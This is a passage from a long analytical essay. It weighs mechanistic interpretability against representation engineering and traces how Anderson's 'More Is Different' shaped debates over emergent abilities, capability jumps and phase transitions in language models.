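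Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed in one 2020 test when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources, and that AI developers should plan on the assumption that it won't work.

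### Reading a concept from the whole network

The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the alternative into reading and control. To read a concept such as truthfulness, researchers show the model contrasting examples, ask it how truthful each one is, and record the activations. They then find the direction along which the activations differ most, and score new statements by how far their activations lie in that direction. For control, they push the activations along the direction and see how the model's answers change.

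Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under the standard scoring, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model got 29.9 per cent right, and a better way of asking raised this to 59.2 per cent. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the truthfulness direction gave 69.8 per cent. They found the direction using only five examples, written by a smaller Llama model, and used five more to choose the layer, without needing to know what any neuron does.

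The method has its own weaknesses. In tests on other question sets, Zou and colleagues found that a direction derived from so few examples occasionally captured a superficial feature of the text, and accuracy dropped. A researcher also has to think of a concept before looking for it. The direction doesn't explain how the model determines what is true, or why that information has so little effect on its ordinary answers.

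### A microprocessor as a test case

Biologists had a version of this argument earlier. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, recalls the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's joke about fixing a radio. In the joke, an engineer traces the components, draws the circuit diagram, and understands the radio. A biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and writes down the noise each radio makes.

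Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did much the same thing to a chip from the Atari game console. It has 3,510 transistors, and other engineers had already reconstructed all of its wiring from microscope images. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it exactly and record every transistor while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They also disabled transistors one at a time:

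| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No effect on any game | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 |

The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, though a careless observer might claim to have found a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring and could run unlimited experiments on it, but they were no closer to understanding how it works.

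The study supports the critics less than it seems to, because its top-down methods didn't do much better. Jonas and Kording averaged activity over regions of the chip and also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. The second method is the closest in the study to representation reading. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real variables of the chip, but finding them gave little insight into how it processes information.

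Engineers do understand this chip from the bottom up. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders form part of the unit that does the arithmetic for each instruction. Each level has its own concepts, as Anderson would expect, but engineers can use those concepts to reconstruct the chip's behaviour from its parts. They had the concepts because they designed the chip, whereas researchers have to discover the corresponding levels in a language model because nobody designed them.

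The chip also weakens one argument against circuits. Zou and colleagues, and later Hendrycks and Hiscott, cite experiments in which networks kept working without entire layers. Zou and colleagues consider this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But the chip still started all three games after the loss of any one of 1,565 transistors (45 per cent of the total), and circuits completely explain its behaviour. Backup routes could have a similar effect in a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied, so the loss of one would often leave others intact.

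### Are networks complex in the same way as the weather?

Weather forecasting supports the critics less than it seems to. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their computer models divide the atmosphere into many cells and use the laws of fluid flow to calculate how each cell affects its neighbours. The models still build the behaviour of the whole from parts, using volumes of air as the parts. The example shows that one should choose the right parts, which is weaker than the claim that reconstruction fails.

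Networks also differ from gases in a way that makes good summaries harder to find. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, in which many simple and nearly identical components produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complex environment. Gases are knowledge-out systems, and language models are knowledge-in systems. Molecules of the same kind are interchangeable, so an average loses little that matters. But training adjusts each weight in a network individually, and a weight that looks like noise in an average may hold part of a fact. Krakauer and colleagues still think knowledge-in systems can have summary variables that make the finer details unnecessary.

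Reconstruction has sometimes succeeded in small networks, as with the transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so the argument has to be about size. The billionfold compression proves less than it seems to. A telephone directory may run to a thousand pages, but one sentence explains how to find a number in it. Similarly, if much of a model's memory stores facts, a short account of how the model retrieves them could be accurate without listing any. It would still miss exceptions, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, but that objection applies to any short description, including the ones they recommend. A truthfulness direction would miss exceptions too, since a single direction in the largest Llama-2 model consists of 8,192 numbers, about one for every 8.5 million weights.

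### How much of a model the features recover

How far has reconstruction from features got in practice? The most detailed figures come from two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a language model's neurons using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They did this for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one:

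| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features available | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the neurons of the 18-layer model with the features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The prompts were moderately hard, because they had left out those that the original got wrong and those where it was at least 80 per cent sure. The test is strict, since an error in one layer feeds into all the later ones. If each of the 17 layers that the transcoder covers had the same independent chance of spoiling the answer, a 50 per cent match would mean that each layer preserved it 96 per cent of the time.

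To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing activity as "error nodes", so that the output matches the original model's exactly. Because this match is built in, it doesn't show that the features work as the original model does. To check that, they changed some activations in both the original model and the version built from features. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

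Each prompt yields an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature influences other features and the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. For one prompt in which the model completes an acronym, they report how much of the important influence remains at several graph sizes, with a score of 1 meaning that the graph accounts for all of it.

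| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe this trade-off, but it is less severe here than they suggest. A graph small enough to draw on a page keeps more than half of the influence. However, using nine times as many nodes improves the score by only half and still leaves some of the influence out.

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms, and that a faithful description apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". These results are a year and a half old and apply to one method, so they are a poor guide to what is possible.

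Some of the failures occur because the transcoder replaces neurons but leaves attention unexplained. When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, B, to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model selected the correct year, 1945. This is a limitation of the tool, and a method that covers attention might remove it.

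Other failures are better evidence for the critics. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request, with scrambled spelling and capitals, for malicious code. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the refusal could not be traced to its source. An average error of 21.7 per cent may therefore be very unevenly spread, with the worst reconstruction on the strange inputs that matter most for safety. Conversely, the J-space holds little of a model's activity but carries most of the effect of an intermediate concept. The share of activity a method recovers is therefore only a rough guide to how much it explains.

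A low reconstruction error can also hide a wrong account of how the model works. The post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a cross-layer transcoder on a toy model whose logic the researchers already knew. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but represented a multi-step computation as a sum of separate single steps. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this, because the shortcut needs fewer of them. The post has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

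### What the large causal graph is evidence of

Krakauer and colleagues quote the remark about the causal graph as a criticism of language models themselves. They compare the models' logic to a Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a simple task in an absurdly complicated way. If they are right, the remark is a problem for top-down research too. The advice to study a higher level works for air because air has simple large-scale laws. If a model's behaviour comes from a vast number of special cases, there may be no compact theory of it at any level.

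But part of the graph's size seems to come from the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger transcoders were even more specialized. To get readable graphs, the researchers group related features by hand, so a person does much of the coarse-graining. A method that found the groups itself could produce much smaller graphs, although nobody knows how much smaller.

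### Taking apart and putting together

Anderson thought that analysis could be fruitful and that synthesis was all but impossible, and most interpretability research is analysis. It starts from a finished network whose behaviour can be observed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from that answer and found features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They did not need to predict from the weights that a language model would know any geography.

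The weakest premise in the argument is therefore that interpretability assembles a whole from its parts. Zou and colleagues associate bottom-up research with composition and top-down research with decomposition. By that standard, tracing an answer back to the features behind it is at least partly top-down. The argument does apply to the more ambitious hope that a complete list of features and circuits would let researchers predict everything a model will do, including in untested situations. A guarantee of safety would need something like that predictive ability. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim to be close to it, and they say that finding no problem in a model with their present methods would be only modest evidence that it is safe.

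Features are also a higher level of description than weights or neurons. A transcoder's feature and a truthfulness direction both summarize activity across many neurons, and they differ mainly in how researchers find them. In representation engineering, a person chooses the concept, whereas a transcoder learns features that people then try to interpret.

This matters when nobody has thought of the right concept. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model planned its rhymes in about half of the poems they studied, although they had expected it to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". A simple probe could have confirmed this planning,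 but only someone who already suspected it would have known to look for it. Jonas and Kording made a similar point about the brain. They thought that testing the right structure would be fairly easy if somebody could first come up with it.

Lindsey and colleagues describe top-down methods as complementary to their own, and Zou and colleagues want both kinds of research. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much effort each kind should get. The disappointing record that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe matters more to that question than anything in Anderson's essay.

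### Smaller aims and intermediate scales

In late 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that interpretability should have more pragmatic aims. A researcher can detect one kind of failure without a complete account of the model, so the reconstruction argument doesn't apply to such work.

Simon and colleagues compare their theory of training to physics and interpretability to biology, and propose that the two fields divide the work and support each other. Nobody would then have to derive a model's behaviour directly from its weights, just as nobody derives how the heart works from quantum mechanics. But this leaves a gap between the two fields, because a theory that predicts the loss, even combined with a collection of circuits, isn't enough to determine what a model will do with an unfamiliar request.

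Greenspan and colleagues want to connect the levels with methods from the renormalization group. They start from the fact that every interpretability tool has a resolution. A sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary might have one feature for scientists, which a larger dictionary splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Neither version is correct for every purpose. They suggest that a tool's finest scale should match the finest scale at which the model has learned any structure, since any finer structure would be an artefact of the tool.

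Researchers would also like guarantees, or at least warning signs, about when they can safely ignore details below a chosen scale. These would directly address the worry about unusual cases, because researchers would know how much error the missing details could cause. The research programme does not yet have such guarantees for any language model, and it still needs a suitable scale along which to coarse-grain a network.

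### What would settle it

The most direct test would be a prediction contest. One team would get a model's representation directions, another its circuits, and a third both. All three would predict how the model responds to new prompts, including odd ones like the scrambled request for malicious code. If the third team did no better than the first, circuits would add nothing to the predictions, and the critics would be right about where to start. If circuits helped mainly on the odd prompts, they would be worth the effort of finding for the cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about.

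It would also help to know how the number of features needed for a good reconstruction grows with the size of the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly twice the error of the 18-layer model despite having three times as many features. The two models differ in many other ways, so testing for a trend would take a series of models trained on the same data. If the number of features needed for a given error grew much faster than the model, a complete catalogue would be impractical for the largest systems, even if it were possible in principle.

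Finally, researchers could test their methods on systems they already understand, as Jonas and Kording advise. The toy model in the transcoder post is one example, and a network built to run a known program would be a harder test. Both sides could use such tests, since a representation direction can misdescribe the network just as a circuit can.

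## How essays on scaling use the phrase

Writers on scaling cite Anderson to say what to expect when networks get bigger, while critics of bottom-up interpretability cite him to say where researchers should start. A blog essay did much to bring his title into the scaling literature, and the title's meaning shifted as later writers reused it.

### Steinhardt's essay

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt wrote a series of essays called "More Is Different for AI". In one of them, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), he takes Anderson's point to be that changes in quantity can bring unexpected changes in quality. He calls any such change "emergence" and uses "phase transition" only for the sharp ones.

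His first example is uranium. A little of it does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, starts a nuclear reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Let $k$ be the average number of further splittings that each one causes. In a small lump, many neutrons escape through the surface and $k$ is below 1. After fifty generations, a thousand splittings dwindle to about five if $k = 0.9$ but grow to about 117,000 if $k = 1.1$. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so $k$ rises with size and at some point passes 1. Here a change in quantity produces a change in quality, but no symmetry breaks. The example also shows that a sharp threshold can be predictable, since physicists estimated the critical mass before anyone had assembled one.

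Some of Steinhardt's other examples are closer to Anderson's idea of new concepts. Steinhardt imagines a highway where 10,000 cars get through in 15 minutes but 20,000 take over an hour. Doubling the cars cuts the flow from 40,000 an hour to less than 20,000. Engineers describe such a jam by the density and flow of traffic, which no single car has. Wetness is likewise a property of many water molecules together, and only a large molecule such as DNA can encode a genome. Steinhardt grants that some changes are gradual, such as the specialization of work in larger societies.

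In his AI examples, "more" refers to a different quantity each time. The first is storage. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars, and IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dates from 1949. The second is computing, which later became cheap enough to make deep networks practical. In both cases, the change was in researchers' methods rather than in any network.

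The third example is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Among GPT-3 models, the score on a translation test rises from 5 to 25 as size increases from 100 million to 400 million parameters. The fourth is grokking, or delayed generalization, as in the modular-addition network, which stays the same size and only trains for longer. Few-shot learning is therefore the only one of the four examples in which a network's behaviour changes because the network has more parts, though Steinhardt notes that the size required depends on the training data.

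A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) described unplanned capabilities that come from scaling alone as a special case of a general phenomenon in the physical sciences. The examples don't support a claim that strong, because they don't show that the networks and the physical systems share a mechanism.

### From an essay to a definition

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) had already used the word "emergence" for large models the year before, without referring to Anderson, in their widely read report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. By emergence they mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". They write that in early machine learning, the way to perform a task emerged from examples. In deep learning the features emerged too, and in the largest models so did abilities such as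 learning from a prompt.

This contrasts learning with programming, so even Hohm's 26-parameter network would have emergent behaviour once trained. Size becomes relevant only at the last step. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Bommasani and colleagues attribute GPT-3's ability to learn from prompts to scale, and add that nobody had trained for this ability or anticipated it. They do not cite "More Is Different", but they thank Steinhardt for feedback, and Rishi Bommasani later co-wrote the paper that gave the field its standard definition of emergence.

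Wei, Tay and colleagues begin *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) with a general definition: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They say they adapted it from Steinhardt and that its roots are in Anderson. They then narrow it for language models, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They conclude from this that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance.

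The conclusion is reasonable if one stresses "simply extrapolating", but other ways of predicting may still work. Wei and colleagues themselves note, for example, that a task with many sequential reasoning steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. If each layer could do one step, an engineer could predict before training that a 24-layer model would fail a 40-step task and that a 48-layer model might succeed. Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data may let a smaller model acquire it.

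"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls a sudden jump in ability as models grow a phase transition, and for that term it cites a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, not Anderson. It describes a phase transition as a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems. Physicists would find this odd, because they often locate a transition by simulating small systems and working out how the change sharpens as the system grows.

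Size also plays a different role. In a magnet, temperature brings about the transition, and the number of spins determines how sharp it is. In Wei and colleagues' definition, size itself brings about the change. No second quantity is left that could go to infinity and sharpen the jump, so the definition has no large-system limit.

### How later texts repeat it

Wei and Bommasani explained their paper to a general audience in *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They credit Anderson's essay with popularizing emergence, although the word does not occur in it. One of their examples is that GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers without explicit training. By this point "emergent" covered both abilities that appear only at scale and abilities that nobody trained for, and these need not be the same. The Othello network's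 board representation, for instance, is emergent in the second sense, but its discoverers did not need to compare models of different sizes to find it.

A few texts keep more of Anderson's argument. *What's in an embedding?* (2024) has a section titled "More is different", which compares predicting single tokens to Newton's laws for a few particles. It argues that large models need a new conceptual framework, just as large collections of particles needed statistical mechanics. This preserves Anderson's idea of two levels with different concepts. But the paper then proposes a new kind of system, the "large knowledge model", and doesn't supply the missing concepts for existing models. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) asks how the large-scale behaviour of models arises from units that researchers understand better. Because most laboratories cannot afford to train such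 models, it suggests studying them the way biologists and astronomers study things they cannot make.

Hong and Hong, who reported a transition in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare, also say Anderson held that each level needs its own effective theories, and that his thesis "legitimizes" the expectation of abrupt, unpredictable reorganizations in large networks. That expectation does not follow from the need for effective theories. The equations of fluid flow are an effective theory of molecules, and they can become useful without any abrupt change as molecules are added.

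The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reads "more" most literally. It quotes Anderson on levels of complexity, and a footnote suggests that for language models the levels could be orders of magnitude of parameters and training compute. GPT-3 would then be about two levels above GPT-2. But Anderson's levels differ in their basic entities and in the concepts that describe them, as cells differ from molecules. Ten litres of water contain ten times as many molecules as one litre, yet the same science describes both. A single network, whatever its size, already has several levels of description in Anderson's sense.

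McKenzie, writing as a physicist, credits Wei and colleagues with making the talk of a phase transition "concrete and rigorous". But he lists what physicists would normally want, including a broken symmetry, an order parameter, and evidence about the infinite system, and he doesn't claim that anyone has found these for language models. The unpredictability doesn't surprise him, because physicists have discovered most new states of matter by luck, in systems they understand far better than language models.

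### The critique by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

Krakauer and colleagues, who read Anderson's "different" as a claim about effective theories, think that almost all of this literature has lost that point. A jump in a benchmark score reveals neither new variables nor the rules they follow. Their example is a program that works only once someone has added its final control loop. Its performance jumps from complete failure to complete success, but the jump doesn't make the success emergent.

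They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

- adding generic parts produces a new organization with a simpler description
- a rapid or discontinuous change produces an organization that calls for a new description
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations
- it discovers a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities
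- what it acquires on one task helps it solve different ones

Only the second condition is about abruptness, and it also requires a new description. They find the evidence for language models incomplete by these standards, though they consider internal world models the most provocative kind. They may be too strict about Othello, where they see only weak evidence that the board representation causes the network's predictions, despite the interventions by Li's group.

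Krakauer and colleagues' second argument is that language models are knowledge-in systems, which take their structure from data, whereas quartz is a knowledge-out system. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, and nobody designed or selected it to do so. Training text already contains a great deal about the world, so a model's new ability may come from the data, and Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it.

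However, training alone can't disqualify a system. Their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocks of birds and Hopfield's memory. The hidden units of a committee machine specialize because of training, but physicists can still describe this specialization with an order parameter and a transition that sharpens with size. Anderson's hierarchy also includes cell biology and psychology, where evolution and learning shape the parts. The distinction is more convincing as a reason to require better evidence. Two magnets of different sizes can be alike in every other respect, whereas "scale" in a language model refers to billions of interdependent weights and a huge body of text, and good scores alone can't show what changed inside the model.

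Krakauer and colleagues also argue that human intelligence does "more with less" by reusing a few compact ideas, and that language models have not shown this ability. Kilov's *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) examines whether this account of human intelligence is accurate. Krakauer and colleagues' reading of Anderson does not depend on whether it is.

Krakauer and colleagues cited the survey with the footnote about orders of magnitude as an illustration of what the field was missing. The survey has since been revised to include much of the critique. The current version keeps the footnote, but it also states that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense, and that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested for an internal mechanism.

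The accounts of emergence in these texts compare as follows:

| Text | Large-system limit | Broken symmetry | New variables | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Yes | Yes, as the main mechanism | Yes, at each level | Yes, from the laws of the parts |
| Bommasani and colleagues | No | No | Only as learned features | Yes |
| Steinhardt | No | No | Implied by some examples | Yes, centrally |
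| Wei and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, by extrapolation |
| *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* | No | No | Yes, in the current version | Yes |
| Krakauer and colleagues | No | As one route to emergence | Yes, as a requirement | Not sufficient |

### What the looser use gets right

Steinhardt's warning was mainly for people who forecast AI by extending trends, and it does not depend on the physics. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) makes the same point in plain terms: scaling laws predict a model's overall loss, but not which specific capabilities it will have.

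A flat trend misled researchers in at least one clear case. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the major changes in architecture they had proposed. Anderson also warned against "simple extrapolation", so writers who cite him on this point are not misquoting him, though he meant extrapolation from the properties of a few particles, not from test scores.

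Steinhardt's further claim, that trends in AI are breaking increasingly often, has much less evidence behind it. He dates his four examples to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so the gaps shrink from twenty years to one. But the first two are changes in a whole field, while grokking, one of the later two, is a result on small artificial datasets. He admits that selection and recency probably bias the list, but still offers to bet on more transitions.

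He also thinks that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far. In *Appendix: More Is Different in Other Domains*, he proposes to test this by seeing whether researchers find robust regularities in machine learning within five years and whether these survive repeated phase transitions. Only the stricter reading of Anderson gives any reason to expect that they will, because the right variables can make a system predictable again. Once physicists understood the broken symmetry in superconductors, Josephson could predict a current that nobody had knowingly observed. The equivalent for language models would be a quantity that researchers can measure in small models and use to predict when a larger one will acquire an ability. Krakauer and colleagues say that no such theory of capabilities exists yet, so nobody can tell in advance which tasks need only a larger network ("more is more")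 and which need a change in its internal structure ("more is different").

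## Are capability jumps new laws?

The best-known capability jump is in arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports how well models of eight sizes add two three-digit numbers after seeing examples in the prompt. The three largest, with 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, got 0.9, 8.4 and 80.4 per cent of the sums right.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* adds two more cases. The first is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30 per cent, while the one with 280 billion scored 60. In the second, Google's models wrote programs, and the share that worked rose from 6 per cent at 68 billion parameters to 13 per cent at 138 billion, after hardly changing over the previous two orders of magnitude. Overall loss still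 falls smoothly with size. A single task is such a small part of what a model predicts that performance on it can change quickly without affecting the total much, just as one day's weather varies more than the seasonal average.

These models are old, but most of the argument about how to read such curves is still about them.

### All tokens right or none

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, suspected the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually count an answer only if every token is right. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

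| Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

More generally, if the loss per token on the task is $\ell$, the chance of getting one token right is $e^{-\ell}$, and for an answer of $k$ tokens

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-k\ell}$$

Loss can fall along a smooth power law while accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test makes the climb look more abrupt, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

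Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, other researchers had marked jumps by hand. These jumps appeared on only four of the 39 preferred metrics, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92 per cent of them. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image networks, for example by giving a network credit only if it classified several handwritten characters in a row correctly.

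Exact matching steepens the curve, but it explains only part of GPT-3's jump. According to the formula, the ratio of the logarithms of two accuracies equals the ratio of the losses, however long the answer is. Going from 8.4 to 80.4 per cent therefore requires the loss on these sums to fall by a factor of 11, while the number of parameters rose by a factor of 13. Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the loss also fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. The exponent is about 0.95, compared with about 0.35 for the removable loss on ordinary text in the Chinchilla data, so the models must also have improved at addition much faster than at text in general.

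Below 6.7 billion parameters the pattern does not hold. Under the same power law, the 2.7-billion-parameter model would get about one sum in 70,000 right, but it got 0.75 per cent right. Lucky guesses could explain the difference. So could a real break in the power law, which Ethan Caballero and colleagues have proposed as an explanation of capability jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some jumps may come from such breaks and others from the metric.

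The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises two objections to the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. First, counting wrong tokens rewards answers that look right. If the correct sum is 1,053, the answers 1,054 and 9,053 each have one wrong digit, though one is off by 1 and the other by 8,000. The survey also questions the formula used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides a model family's total gain by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent give only 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump, although most people would call the last step one.

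Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments support only the narrower claim that some scores exaggerate how sudden a change was. A gradual change can still produce a new organization. The network that learned modular addition built up its mechanism well before its test accuracy rose, and a magnet's order parameter rises continuously from zero.

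### A threshold in the loss

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of capability jumps as contested, and two groups have found jumps that remain under smoother scores.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 test sets against the models' pre-training loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss got practically the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

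Scores improved from the start on eight of the test sets. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and math word problems in English and in Chinese), models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next tokens is about one in nine. Scores on these four sets then climbed gradually as the loss fell further.

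Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for the two exams with smoother measures. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss. The Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, was already improving before that, but it can improve just because a model becomes less confident. A model that puts 0.7 on a random option and 0.1 on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it puts 0.25 on every option instead, its score improves to 0.75, though its probabilities still carry no information about the answers. The models reached 0.75 only at the threshold. This matters for the dispute because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that the jumps of another model family, LaMDA, disappear.

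A threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size if every model reads the same amount of text. Suppose the loss is $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, and an ability needs a loss below $\eta$. Then it appears at

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A smaller model can gain the same capability if it trains on more text or better data. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and about a thirteenth of the parameters. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports the same pattern in transformers that learn to recall earlier parts of their input. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but all except the smallest learned it at nearly the same loss.

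This relation is closer to a law than a jump in a score is. The loss is a coarse variable, and once it is known, the number of parameters and the amount of text do not help predict performance on these tests. The relation is limited, though, because loss values depend on the tokenizer and the training text, so the 2.2 threshold does not apply to a model trained on something else. Nobody has derived the number. Du and colleagues suspect that the four test sets are simply harder, and they do not promise further thresholds at lower losses.

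### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this at each model size with 200 random seeds, which determine a run's starting weights and the order of its data.

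At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one. A researcher with one run per size would see a jump whose location depended partly on luck. Some seeds gave a smooth curve and others a sudden one. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

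One change was abrupt even across seeds. Successful runs appeared once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. Single-layer networks added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never managed the longer numbers, however wide the networks were. The smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did.

Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, then continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, nearly all of the 80 runs scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10 per cent, some runs stayed near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more, and above 20 per cent all of them scored at least 25 per cent. The losses on MMLU also formed clusters, but the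 losses on the training text did not. With the 10 per cent mix, every run of a model three times as large reached the higher-scoring cluster. Because these models were partly retrained, the results are only indirect evidence about models trained from scratch.

### What would have to sharpen

Reversing a weak magnetic field makes a magnet switch direction, and the switch is sharper in a magnet with more spins. A magnet of a thousand spins switches over a range of fields ten times narrower than a magnet of a hundred. In a capability plot, as in Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, size is the only variable driving the change, so there is no separate variable to sharpen it. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), for example, models emergent abilities as a thermodynamic phase transition that happens as a model's width, depth or parameter count grows.

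Size can drive a proper transition if it is part of a ratio. A Hopfield network that has to store 138 patterns fails with 900 units and works with 1,100, because the extra units bring the load below the limit of 0.138 patterns per unit. A steep curve for one task cannot show whether the change sharpens as the network grows. Testing that requires increasing the patterns and units together and checking whether recall fails over a narrower range of loads.

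For language models, a test could work as follows. Researchers would choose something other than size to vary, such as the share of relevant examples in the training data. They would train many seeds at each of several sizes, score them with a smooth measure, and record the range over which the score rises. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) writes down the standard formula as a hypothesis about transformers, with $N$ for the number of parameters, $\gamma$ for the control parameter and $m$ for the order parameter:

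$$m(\gamma; N) \approx N^{-\beta/\nu}\,F\big((\gamma - \gamma_c)\,N^{1/\nu}\big)$$

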